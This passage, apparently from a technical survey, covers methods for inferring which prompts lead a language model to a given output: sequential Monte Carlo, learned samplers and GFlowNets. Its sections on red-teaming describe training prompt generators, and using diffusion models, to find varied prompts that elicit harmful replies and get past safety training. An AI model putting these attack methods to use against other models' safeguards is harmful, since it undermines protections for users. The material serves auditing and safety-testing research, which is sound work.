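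Loula and colleagues apply SMC to computer code and other formal languages, using hand-written twists. To write Python, for example, they run the unfinished program after each line and drop it if it causes an error. With ten particles, this raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on a set of data-science problems from 21% to 41%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 53% to 62% on database queries and from 6% to 42% on writing formal descriptions of goals. On three of their four tasks, SMC with a tenth of the particles did at least as well as importance sampling. Methods that came closer to the intended posterior tended to perform better, which suggests that the gains came from better sampling and not just from filtering out errors.

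Most of this success depends on being able to detect errors in a partial program, whereas a partial prompt gives no such definite sign. Loula and colleagues list one kind of check that would carry over to prompts, which is to complete a partial text several times and average the scores. Here, the prior would finish the partial prompt in several ways, and the average likelihood of $y$ would give an unbiased estimate of the optimal twist. With 100 particles, 20 tokens and ten completions each time, the target model has to score $y$ for 20,000 prompts. Ten completions are also too few to find a rare ending that works.

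### When the particles share one opening

Resampling copies good particles, and the copies have the same tokens up to that point. SMC never changes an earlier token, so once no particle has a given opening, that opening can't return. After many rounds, all the surviving prompts may descend from one early particle.

This can happen even with perfect twists. Suppose that half of the posterior's prompts start with "The" and half with "Repeat", and that every particle always has the same weight. Ten particles start evenly split, and the program resamples them independently after each of 20 tokens. Two random draws from the final population will then start with different words about 6% of the time on average, instead of 50%, so most runs will end with only one kind of prompt. With 100 particles, the two draws will differ 41% of the time.

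The effective sample size does not reveal the problem, because the weights are usually all equal right after resampling. It then equals the number of particles, even if they are all copies of one prompt. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) points out this mismatch in models that generate text by gradually filling in masks. An auditor who gets 100 prompts from one run should therefore not count them as 100 independent samples.

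The simplest remedy is to resample less often. In the example with "The" and "Repeat", a program that waits for the effective sample size to fall would never resample, since the weights stay equal. Another remedy is to make resampling less random. *Systematic* resampling spaces its choices evenly along the list of weights, so a particle whose expected number of copies is one gets exactly one. Lew and colleagues go further and resample without replacement. They extend each particle in several ways, then choose a smaller set in which no extension appears twice. Their software also reduces the computation that copies need by storing the model's internal results for each opening and reusing them.

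A program can also edit the particles after resampling. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) proposes changes to each partial text and accepts or rejects them with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, so that duplicates become different without changing the distribution. Combining the two methods helps because SMC finds promising regions and MCMC can correct an early token.

Running the whole program several times is also worthwhile, because each run makes its own early choices and may settle on a different kind of prompt. To combine the runs, one weights each run's samples by that run's estimate of $Z$. If one run ends with variations on the pangram and an estimate of 0.003, and another ends with instructions to repeat a phrase and an estimate of 0.001, the combined sample should give the first group three times the weight of the second.

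### When the twists are wrong

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove how many particles are enough when the twists are imperfect. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which one more token can increase the optimal twist. Let $D$ be an upper limit on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the true distribution over openings and the one that the twists imply. If the prior proposes the tokens, the sampling error is at most

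$$n \sqrt{\frac{C\,(D + 1)}{K}},$$

where $n$ is the length and $K$ the number of particles. The error here is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. To keep the same guarantee for a prompt twice as long, one needs four times as many particles.

In the two-token example, $C$ is $0.3/0.039$, or about 7.7. With perfect twists, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.1 with about 3,100 particles. SMC needs far fewer for such a small problem, so the bound is more useful for showing which factors matter than for setting the number of particles. For prompts, $C$ is the main concern. If $y$ depends on a name with a prior probability of one in a million, the twist can jump by a factor of up to a million when the name appears. Good twists do not help if the name is never sampled from the prior, but a twist-induced proposal does, because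 it can raise the probability of sampling the name.

Golowich and colleagues show that even with perfect twists, if ordinary SMC proposes tokens from the prior, the number of particles may have to grow at least in proportion to the square root of the length. In their remedy, the program draws a token from the prior, accepts it with probability proportional to the ratio of the new twist to the old, and repeats until it has enough particles. In the two-token example, it could accept *b* every time and *a* one time in 30. Accepted tokens would then be *b* 77% of the time, which is exactly right, so a single particle is enough. This gives the benefit of the twist-induced proposal without computing a twist for every token in the vocabulary, although the program may have to draw many tokens before it accepts one.

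Golowich and colleagues prove that when the twists are off by only a constant factor, any method of this kind that does not look ahead still needs more particles as the sequence gets longer, though the number may grow very slowly. They also ran an experiment in which they sampled from a model under one prompt while aiming for its outputs under another. SMC's error rose with the size of the jumps and the inaccuracy of the twists, as their theory predicts.

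On most of the mathematics problems in the Math500 collection, SMC with 32 particles was more accurate than picking the best of 32 complete answers. But more accurate twists did not lead to more correct answers, and often led to fewer. Loula and colleagues, by contrast, had found that better sampling went with better results. The two findings are compatible because a solver needs only one correct answer, and twists that exaggerate the promise of good openings may help find it sooner. That advantage disappears when the samples have to appear in the right proportions.

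SMC can also avoid partial prompts altogether. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* includes a version whose particles are complete hypotheses in plain language, which pass through a series of tempered posteriors that give the data increasing influence. Applied to prompts, this would start with draws from the prior and raise the power of the likelihood from 0 to 1 in small steps. When the power rises from $\lambda$ to $\lambda'$, each prompt gets the weight $p(y \mid x)^{\lambda' - \lambda}$. No twist is needed because every prompt is complete. But resampling alone can only copy prompts already in the population, so a language model has to rewrite the duplicates to find good new prompts. These rewrites need the same acceptance step as in MCMC.

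## Training a model to draw the samples: GFlowNets and variational methods

MCMC and SMC do much of their computation only after an auditor has chosen a target output, and they must repeat it for each new output. An *amortised* sampler is a language model trained to generate prompts that could have led to a given output, so most of its computation happens in advance, during training.

The main argument for amortised sampling is that it can save computation. *Proof Flow* (2024), a study of models that write formal mathematical proofs, explains that training replaces the Monte Carlo computation at each use, so the computation spent on training is spread across all later samples. Writing a 20-token prompt then takes 20 steps of one language model, with no rejected edits, no particles and no calls to the target model. Each prompt is an independent sample from the generator. The sampler can also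 generalise to new outputs. For example, a model that can produce the first half of a pangram from the second half may be able to do the same with a proverb it has never seen. Whether training reduces the total computation depends on how many samples the auditor needs.

The main objection to a trained sampler is that drawing more samples does not reduce its error, whereas a longer Markov chain or more particles would bring the samples closer to the posterior. The kind of error depends largely on the quantity that training minimises.

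### Two directions of divergence

Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a sampler $q$ and the posterior in both directions. The *forward* divergence averages over prompts from the posterior, and the *reverse* divergence averages over prompts from the sampler:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x \mid y) \log \frac{p(x \mid y)}{q(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x \mid y)}.$$

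The table compares three poor samplers for the butler example.

| Sampler | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks how murder mysteries end | infinite | 0.64 |
| Picks the four prompts equally often | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Draws from the prior | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The reverse divergence is nearly the same for a sampler that returns the same question every time and one that returns gibberish a quarter of the time. The forward divergence is infinite for the repetitive sampler, because that sampler gives zero probability to prompts that have positive probability under the posterior.

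*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the forward divergence mode-covering and the reverse divergence mode-seeking. A *mode* is a region of high probability, here one kind of prompt. Covering every mode matters most to an auditor who plans to correct the samples with importance weights, because the forward divergence determines how many draws that takes. An auditor who will only read ten prompts may care more about avoiding nonsense.

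### Learning from simulated pairs

To minimise the forward divergence, one can use the same simulated pairs as for learning twists: prompts from the prior, each with the target model's reply. A language model learns to predict the prompt from the reply by ordinary supervised training. Each prompt is an exact posterior sample for its reply, so the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log q(x \mid y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid y) \,\|\, q(x \mid y)\big)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

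The constant is the average entropy of the posteriors, which does not depend on $q$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training produces a single posterior sampler that works for every output.

This method needs only text from the target model, not probabilities, so an auditor can use it on a model available only through a paid interface. It also doesn't need to search for good prompts. The sampler can be any text generator, including a reverse-order language model, which writes from the last token to the first.

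Its weakness is that the average over $p(y)$ gives rare outputs little weight. In the butler example, about 5,688 of a million simulated pairs contain the line, which is plenty. But an output with a probability of one in a billion has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million pairs. Errors on that output also barely affect the loss. A forward divergence of 20 would make the samples useless but add only $2 \times 10^{-8}$ to the average.

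Almost any particular 50-token reply is rare in this sense. The sampler may still generalise well to replies typical of the target model, but it is much less reliable for atypical ones.

One could instead train on posterior samples for the chosen output alone, but drawing those samples is the original problem. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this difficulty as the reason forward-divergence training is rare in reinforcement learning, despite its better coverage.

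### Rewarding prompts that work

A *variational* method picks a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Here the family consists of everything a language model can represent with different parameters. The usual objective is the one from the discussion of tempering, with $\beta = 1$:

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log p(y \mid x)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0).$$

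Writing out the divergence and applying Bayes' rule gives

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\log \frac{p_0(x)\, p(y \mid x)}{q(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\log \frac{Z\, p(x \mid y)}{q(x)}\right] = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(x \mid y)\big).$$

Since $\log Z$ does not depend on $q$, maximising $J$ is the same as minimising the reverse divergence, and the only maximiser is the posterior. Training does not require the value of $Z$.

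*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this argument about the standard way of training language models on human preferences. For any reward $r(x)$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the optimal distribution is proportional to $p_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$. Setting $r(x) = \log p(y \mid x)$ and $\beta = 1$ gives the prior times the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence and notes that the proof is the same as the basic justification of variational inference.

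Because a divergence is never negative, $J(q)$ is also a lower bound on $\log Z$. For the sampler that always produces the prompt asking how murder mysteries end, $J(q) = \log 0.003 = -5.81$, while $\log Z$ is $-5.17$. The difference of 0.64 is the reverse divergence in the table. An auditor who does not know $Z$ can compute only $J(q)$, and could not tell from a score of $-5.81$ alone that three kinds of prompt are missing.

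### Why the sampler can collapse onto a few prompts

If the posterior is the optimum of the training objective, a sampler trained this way should return every likely kind of prompt. In practice, it may return variations on only one kind, for two different reasons.

Without the KL penalty, the objective has a collapsed optimum, where the sampler puts all its probability on the prompts with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that better exploration does not help, because even a program that examined every text equally often would reach the same solution. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves for a simple model that two common training algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, end with all the probability on one answer if they have no KL penalty and take small enough steps, even when several answers are good.

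A weak penalty can have nearly the same effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum for the butler example raises the likelihood to the tenth power, and nearly all the probability goes to the gibberish. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that collapse can still occur with a KL penalty, depending on its weight, and that many studies have found less varied text after preference training despite the penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that the penalty does preserve variety when the original model is reasonably capable, but reduces training accuracy somewhat.

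The other reason is that training fails to reach a good optimum. Training usually draws prompts from the current sampler and makes the better ones more likely, so a kind of prompt that the sampler never produces doesn't affect the updates.

Suppose that half of the posterior for "over the lazy dog" consists of openings of the pangram and half of instructions to repeat the phrase. If the sampler gives the instructions a total probability $s$, the average push on the log-odds of writing one is

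$$s\,(1-s)\,\log\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

At $s = 10^{-6}$ this is about 0.000014, even though the correct value of $s$ is 0.5. The forward divergence gives a push of $0.5 - s$, about 36,000 times stronger. The reverse objective does favour writing more instructions, but a program that draws a thousand prompts per step will draw an instruction in only about one step in a thousand.

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024) show both kinds of failure in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*. Their prior has 25 separate clusters of points, and the likelihood rules out all but nine. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty collapsed onto part of the posterior. A carefully tuned penalty prevented the collapse, but the proportions were still inaccurate.

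Reversing the usual penalty, from $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$ to $\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, q)$, would give an auditor more varied samples, but their proportions would no longer reflect posterior probabilities. The derivation above relies on the usual penalty, and reversing it changes the optimum to something other than the posterior. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reversed the penalty for models that solve problems with checkable answers, and found several styles of solution where the usual penalty had left only one.

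### Trajectory balance

*GFlowNets*, short for generative flow networks, build an object step by step and learn to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. For prompt inference, the reward is $R(x) = p_0(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, which is proportional to the posterior. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced GFlowNets in 2021, and early uses included proposing varied candidates in scientific discovery, such as biological sequences.

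One can picture the reward as water. A quantity $Z$ flows in at the empty prompt and divides at every token, and the amount that arrives at each finished prompt should equal that prompt's reward. The share of the water that reaches $x$ is $q(x)$, so the condition is

$$Z_\theta\, q(x) = p_0(x)\, p(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

where $Z_\theta$ is a number that the program learns along with the sampler. Summing both sides over all prompts gives $Z_\theta = Z$, because the probabilities $q(x)$ add up to 1. Dividing by $Z$ then gives $q(x) = p(x \mid y)$. A sampler that meets the condition everywhere therefore draws from the exact posterior.

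The *trajectory-balance loss* is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \Big(\log Z_\theta + \sum_{t} \log q(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}) - \log p_0(x) - \log p(y \mid x)\Big)^2.$$

The sum includes the token that ends the prompt. GFlowNets for other objects, such as molecules, also need a rule for dividing credit among the different orders of assembling the same object. Text written from left to right has only one order, so it doesn't need this rule. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) cites the general result that once such a rule is fixed, the loss has a unique minimum, and the sampler at that minimum matches the target distribution.

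The two-token example from the discussion of SMC provides a simple check. Suppose the sampler starts as a copy of the prior and $Z_\theta$ is already correct at 0.039. The gap listed in the table is the value of the expression inside the square.

| Prompt | Reward | $q(x)$ at the start | Gap at the start | $q(x)$ after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.0045 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.115 |
| ab | 0.0045 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.115 |
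| ba | 0.025 | 0.05 | −2.55 | 0.641 |
| bb | 0.005 | 0.05 | −0.94 | 0.128 |

A positive gap means the sampler writes the prompt too often, so training lowers the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, and it raises them when the gap is negative. The gaps all reach zero when the sampler opens with *b* 77% of the time and follows it with *a* five times in six. Prompt *ba* then has probability $0.769 \times 0.833 = 0.641$, and multiplying that by $0.039$ gives its reward, $0.025$.

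The flow through the opening *a* is 0.009 and the flow through *b* is 0.030. Each is the opening's prior probability times its optimal twist, $0.9 \times 0.01$ for *a* and $0.1 \times 0.3$ for *b*. A perfectly trained GFlowNet thus chooses its tokens exactly as SMC would with perfect twists and the twist-induced proposal. It learns the product of prior and twist as a single distribution, so one language model replaces separate models for the prior and the twist.

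Earlier GFlowNet losses compared the flow only at neighbouring steps, so when training found a good object, the learning signal had to pass back one step at a time to the early choices that led to it. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the whole-sequence loss to correct every step at once, but warned that long sequences may make the updates noisier.

### Training on prompts from other sources

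The trajectory-balance loss seems to promise better coverage than the variational objective, but on prompts that the sampler itself has just written, the two give the same updates. The average gradient of the loss over such prompts is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[(\log Z_\theta + \log q(x) - \log R(x))\,\nabla \log q(x)\big] = 2\,\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(x \mid y)\big).$$

The constant $\log Z_\theta$ drops out because $\nabla \log q(x)$ averages to zero under $q$. *Beyond Mode Collapse* similarly criticises FlowRL, a flow-based method for training models to reason, because it still minimises the reverse divergence and therefore tends to favour some modes. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) shows that a variant of the loss is equivalent to Trust-PCL, an earlier reinforcement-learning algorithm.

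Training on other prompts as well helps with coverage. At the optimum, the gap is zero for every prompt, whatever its source, so the program can use old prompts from a stored collection (a *replay buffer*), prompts the sampler writes at a higher temperature, or prompts an auditor types in by hand. In the "over the lazy dog" example, suppose someone adds an instruction to repeat the phrase to the buffer, and the sampler gives it a millionth of its proper probability. Its gap is $\log 10^{-6}$, or about $-14$, so each time the program picks it from the buffer, the update pushes the sampler strongly towards such prompts, even if the sampler has not yet written one itself.

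An optimiser such as a substitution search can find prompts that work, and the GFlowNet can then learn how often to write them. Gibberish in the buffer does little lasting damage because the reward includes the prompt's prior probability, which is tiny for gibberish. Supervised training on the same prompts would teach the sampler to write gibberish as often as the buffer contains it.

A buffer can supply only the kinds of prompt that someone has thought of or a search has found. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) encountered this limit in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, when they trained a model to write the steps between a sum and its answer. With 50 worked examples in the buffer at the start, the model learned to solve 41% of sums longer than any in training, compared with 13% after supervised training and 6% after PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.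 With no examples in the buffer, it performed poorly.

### Filling in the missing sentence of a story

Hu and colleagues were the first to train large language models in this way for a range of inference problems. They describe *reverse generation*, writing the text that comes before a given passage, as a special case of infilling. Prompt inference is reverse generation, except that the prior and the likelihood can come from different models.

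Their infilling experiment used a collection of five-sentence stories. The sampler read the first three sentences and the last, and had to write the fourth. The reward was the probability of the complete story under GPT-2 Large, after that model had trained on the whole collection. With the given sentences fixed, this is proportional to the prior probability of the fourth sentence times the likelihood of the ending. The researchers trained the sampler on 900 stories for 1,000 steps and tested it on 100 others.

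They used a modified loss that needs no estimate of $Z$. In this setting, any opening can also count as a finished text. The flow through an opening, multiplied by the probability of stopping there, must equal the opening's reward as a finished text, so the flow is that reward divided by the stopping probability. The loss then compares the flows at every pair of positions in the text. This requires computing a reward for every opening. For a 20-token prompt, the target model would have to score $y$ about 20 times instead of once.

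One comparison model was only instructed to write the middle of the story, and the other was trained on the real fourth sentences of the same 900 stories. BERTScore and BLEU in the table measure similarity to the real sentence, and GPT-4 rated the coherence of each completed story from 1 to 5.

| Method | BERTScore | BLEU | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.081 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
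| Supervised training | 0.094 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| GFlowNet training | 0.184 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

Stories with their original sentences scored 4.3. In one test story, a lonely man considers going back to a former wife, then makes a decision that leaves him happy. In the original, he gets a puppy. The GFlowNet produced one sentence that fits, in which he gets a dog for the family, and another that fits badly, in which he wants to sit alone in a room.

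The results are good evidence that one sampler can work for many outputs, since none of the test stories appeared in its training. They are weaker evidence that it samples the posterior, because each sampled sentence can resemble the original even if the sampler doesn't draw sentences in proportion to their posterior probability. Nobody measured the divergence from the posterior. The reward temperature also fell to 0.85 by the end of training, so training targeted a somewhat sharpened version of the posterior.

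The table also doesn't show that GFlowNets beat supervised training in general. The supervised model had only 900 real sentences to learn from, while simulated pairs would be unlimited. In the infilling experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where exact samples were plentiful, imitating them worked best. GFlowNets have the advantage when exact samples are scarce but the reward is easy to compute, as when an auditor has one rare output and access to the target model's probabilities.

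Hu and colleagues checked proportions directly in a simpler experiment, asking a six-billion-parameter model for random integers. The model strongly favoured some numbers over others. GFlowNet training cut the divergence from a uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. PPO taught the model to give valid numbers but left their distribution uneven. Every valid number earned the same reward, so PPO's objective gave the model no incentive to produce neglected numbers more often. The experiment therefore compares two objectives as much as two algorithms, and it covers about a hundred possible outputs, far fewer than the number of possible prompts.

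### Varied prompts for safety testing

In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied the method to prompts themselves, training a prompt-writing model with the trajectory-balance loss. Red-teaming is the practice of looking for prompts that elicit harmful replies so that developers can correct them. The reward combined a prompt's prior probability with a classifier's score for the replies, so the model performs inversion for a class of outputs instead of one fixed text.

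Ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed onto a single prompt. A version with added rewards for novelty usually failed to find prompts that were both varied and effective. The GFlowNet found such prompts against models with little safety training. Against models with more safety training, few prompts earned any reward, and the GFlowNet's success rate fell sharply. The results also depended heavily on the weight the reward gave the classifier relative to the prior. Too much weight risked producing odd text that exploited the classifier's mistakes, and too little produced fluent prompts that did not work.

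Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They kept the prompts from the first stage that passed thresholds for effectiveness and fluency, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them. This took less than 5% of the total training time and made the results better and less sensitive to the weights. They could also adapt to a new target model by rescoring the stored prompts, without repeating the first stage. But imitation treats every stored prompt as equally important, so the final model no longer samples in proportion to the reward. It generates varied test cases well, but how often it produces a prompt is only weak evidence of how likely that prompt is.

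The reward also differs from a likelihood. Lee and colleagues averaged the *logarithm* of the classifier's score over several replies, whereas the probability of a behaviour is the average of the score itself. If a prompt scores 0.99 on half of its replies and 0.0001 on the other half, the average score is about 0.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 0.01. Averaging logarithms therefore favours prompts that work every time, and would miss ordinary messages that only occasionally get a very bad reply.

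Varied prompts helped with safety training. The researchers trained copies of a small chat model to refuse prompts, using a different red-teaming method's prompts for each copy. The copy trained on the two-stage GFlowNet's prompts was the best at resisting prompts from the other reinforcement-learning methods, and its performance on six general tests hardly changed. The other copies remained vulnerable to the GFlowNet's prompts. This supports sampling many prompts over searching for a single one when the aim is to repair a model, because a model that learns to refuse one prompt may still fail on many others.

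### Making the training stable

Learning $Z_\theta$ is one source of instability, because an error in it shifts the gap for every prompt in the same direction. In *GFlowPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write better instructions for other models and found that learning $\log Z$ explicitly was unstable. They instead estimated $\log Z$ from each batch of prompts by averaging $\log R(x) - \log q(x)$, and smoothed the estimate over time.

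If the batch comes from the sampler, this average estimates $J(q)$, the lower bound on $\log Z$. In the two-token example, a sampler equal to the prior would give an estimate of 0.0136 for $Z$ instead of the correct 0.039. The estimate rises to the correct value as the sampler approaches the posterior, so the early error is temporary.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove $Z$ by comparing prompts in pairs. For any two prompts, the posterior satisfies

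$$\log \frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)} = \log \frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)},$$

and $Z$ does not appear. Prompt *ba* should be five times as common as *bb*, for example, whatever the total reward of all the prompts may be. Kwon and colleagues also report that noisy rewards speed up collapse in red-teaming. Their program ignores comparisons that the noise makes unreliable, and it includes a term to keep the sampler from settling on gibberish. Inferring prompts for one fixed text avoids this kind of noise, because the target model gives the exact likelihood of the text, while a red-teaming program has to judge a prompt from a few random replies.

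Cho and colleagues also tested training on stored prompts, which raised average accuracy across ten tasks from 74.4% to 75.2%. Accuracy rose more, to 78.0%, when they instead repeatedly inserted some of the best earlier prompts and some randomly chosen ones into the instructions of both the prompt-writing model and the model that served as the prior. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 80.2%.

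The device makes the search more efficient, but it changes the prior during training. The sampler's target distribution therefore depends on what the search has already found, and the prompts it returns are not samples from any posterior fixed in advance. This hardly matters to Cho and colleagues, because they keep only the best instruction. They added the device because they observed that GFlowNets can focus on only a relatively narrow region of prompts at a time. That is more troubling for an auditor, since sampling in proportion to reward should prevent it. Each new task also needs its own training run of about two hours on a high-end processor.

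### One sampler for many outputs

To amortise over outputs, the sampler has to take $y$ as an input, and the single number $\log Z_\theta$ has to become a function of $y$. Venkatraman and colleagues describe this extension and note that it lets the sampler generalise to values of $y$ not seen in training. An auditor could also use the learned function to estimate quickly how often users would see a given output, but the estimate would be least reliable for the rare outputs that matter most.

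The auditor must also choose which outputs to train on. Simulated pairs use the target model's own replies, in proportion to how often they occur. The trajectory-balance loss works with any collection of outputs, so the auditor could train on a thousand kinds of reply that the model should never give. The investigator agents of Li and colleagues are also models that write prompts given a target output.

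Venkatraman and colleagues developed their version of the loss for *diffusion models*. A diffusion language model does not write from left to right. It typically starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over a number of rounds, in any order. The same text can therefore arise along many different paths, and adding up their probabilities to get $p_0(x)$ is too expensive. *Relative* trajectory balance compares single paths instead. For a path $\tau$ that ends in the prompt $x$, it requires

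$$Z_\theta\, q(\tau) = p_0(\tau)\, p(y \mid x).$$

Summing over all paths that end in $x$ gives the original condition, $Z_\theta\, q(x) = p_0(x)\, p(y \mid x)$. The sampler can therefore learn the posterior for a diffusion prior without computing the prior probability of a complete prompt. In the experiment with 25 clusters, a sampler trained this way came close to the true posterior.

### Diffusion models as ready-made prompt samplers

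A diffusion language model can also propose prompts without further training. It can fill blanks in any order, so one can fix the reply and have the model fill in the prompt. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) presents this as amortised inference. The model has learned a joint distribution over prompts and replies from its training text, so filling in the prompt approximates a draw from that distribution's posterior over prompts given the reply.

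The study used the method to test the safety of other models. The prompts were more varied than those from the optimisation methods in the comparison and had perplexity similar to that of ordinary user messages. Base models produced much better prompts than versions trained to follow instructions, apparently because practice at answering questions weakens a model's ability to work backwards from an answer. The study therefore suggests that developers could release only the instruction-following versions.

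If each sampled prompt has probability $\alpha$ of succeeding on the target model, then at least one of $N$ independent samples succeeds with probability $1 - (1-\alpha)^N$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a hundred samples give a 63% chance and five hundred give more than 99%. The study proves that $\alpha$ cannot be small if successful prompts are common in a reference distribution that both the diffusion model and the target resemble closely. The theorem guarantees nothing when successful prompts are too rare. For example, if they make up 1% of the reference posterior and the diffusion model's error could be 5%, the theorem allows $\alpha$ to be zero.

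The samples were not exact even for the diffusion model, because the program took the most probable tokens instead of drawing them at random. The larger problem for an auditor is that the distribution is the diffusion model's and not the target's. The diffusion model proposes messages that tend to precede such a reply in text generally, without any information about the target's peculiarities. For example, given the sexual advance that the chatbot made in reply to a question about grout cleaner, a diffusion model would probably propose flirtatious messages. These might well elicit the reply, but they would not lead anyone to the question about grout. Suhail and colleagues had the same worry about inverse models trained on natural text.

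An auditor can compute the target model's likelihood of $y$ given each prompt the diffusion model proposes, then keep prompts in proportion to their importance weights. These weights also require the probability with which the diffusion model proposed each prompt, which is again a sum over many paths. A left-to-right sampler gives this probability directly, so importance weighting, MCMC or SMC can correct its errors, as long as it gives nonzero probability to every prompt that has nonzero posterior probability.

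## Whether sampled prompts are more natural than optimised ones

Supporters of sampling often recommend it because it gives more natural prompts. "Natural" can mean three things, and the evidence is better for some than for others. A prompt may be *probable*, meaning that a language model gives it a low perplexity. It may be *typical* of a distribution, meaning that it resembles most samples from it. Or people may judge that a user would write it.

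A prompt's probability under a language model is an imperfect measure of how natural it is. One word repeated many times can be very probable without being typical of what people write, and users send messages full of spelling mistakes every day even though such messages have a low probability. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) finds that probability and quality trade off against each other in models tuned on human feedback.

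### Typical prompts and most probable prompts

Suppose that one odd prompt has a joint weight (prior times likelihood) of $10^{-6}$, and that 10,000 ordinary prompts have $10^{-8}$ each. These numbers are invented. The odd prompt is a hundred times more probable than any other, so a perfect search for the MAP prompt returns it. But the ordinary prompts have a total weight of $10^{-4}$, which leaves the odd one with only

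$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6} + 10^{-4}} \approx 1\%$$

of the posterior. A sampler returns it in about one draw in a hundred. The other draws are ordinary prompts, and hardly any of them repeat.

A heavier fluency penalty may not help the search. If the prompt it finds is odd because it is very short and generic, that prompt has a high prior probability, so a heavier penalty would favour it even more.

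Information theory makes typicality precise. If a source of symbols has entropy $H$ per symbol, a sequence $x$ of length $T$ is typical when its average improbability is close to $H$:

$$\left| -\tfrac{1}{T}\log p(x) - H \right| < \varepsilon.$$

For long sequences from a well-behaved source, nearly all the probability lies in this set, but the most probable sequence is often outside it. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence, 100 heads, is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about $10^{28}$ sequences with that split, and in practice 100 flips will never all land heads.

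Meister and colleagues warn that a typical draw from a language model may not resemble human text, because the model only approximates human language. Likewise, a typical draw from a prompt posterior resembles what users write only if the prior does.

The best prompt for a model can be atypical even when the model is perfect. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied predictors of coin flips, which are simple enough that a program can try every prompt. In one experiment, the training sequences came equally often from two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that did so 70% of the time. The prompt was a series of flips, and the task was to make the predictor imitate the 70% coin.

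The best prompt of ten flips has ten heads, rather than the seven one might expect. Each head multiplies the predictor's odds on the 70% coin by $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$, and each tail by $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. Seven heads and three tails give odds of about 340 to 1, while ten heads give about 276,000 to 1.

Adding a prior to the search does not change this answer. If the prior is the distribution of the training sequences, and the target output is long enough to leave no doubt about which coin produced it, the posterior over prompts is the distribution of ten flips of the 70% coin. Its most probable sequence is still ten heads, which the coin produces with a probability of only $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. A sampler instead returns sequences with seven heads on average.

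### Evidence from machine translation

The best evidence about the modes of real text models comes from translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences under a translation model. Every added token lowers the probability of a text, so their search could abandon a partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one so far, without risk of missing the most probable translation.

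For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. The usual approximate search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the exact search scored 2.1. The approximate search had hidden this problem by missing the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from similar models for three language pairs. The empty string never came up for most sentences, and for the rest it appeared 1.2 times per thousand draws on average. The samples generally resembled human translations more closely in length and word choice than the search results did.

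Yet the average sample was a worse translation than the search result, scoring up to 14.4 points lower on METEOR, another automatic score. Readers would therefore not necessarily rate typical text highest. This matters less to an auditor, who wants to know what users would send, than to someone who needs one good translation.

To get a single translation, Eikema and Aziz choose the sample that is most similar on average to the other samples. With 30 samples, this was often about as good as the usual search, and better for some languages with little training data. An auditor with room for only one prompt in a report could choose it the same way. This would rule out the odd prompt in the invented example, because it resembles none of the others.

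Eikema and Aziz object to the mode partly because it has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts this but looks for what makes modes bad. A tiny probability alone does not make a prompt strange, since each of the 10,000 ordinary prompts in the example is even less probable.

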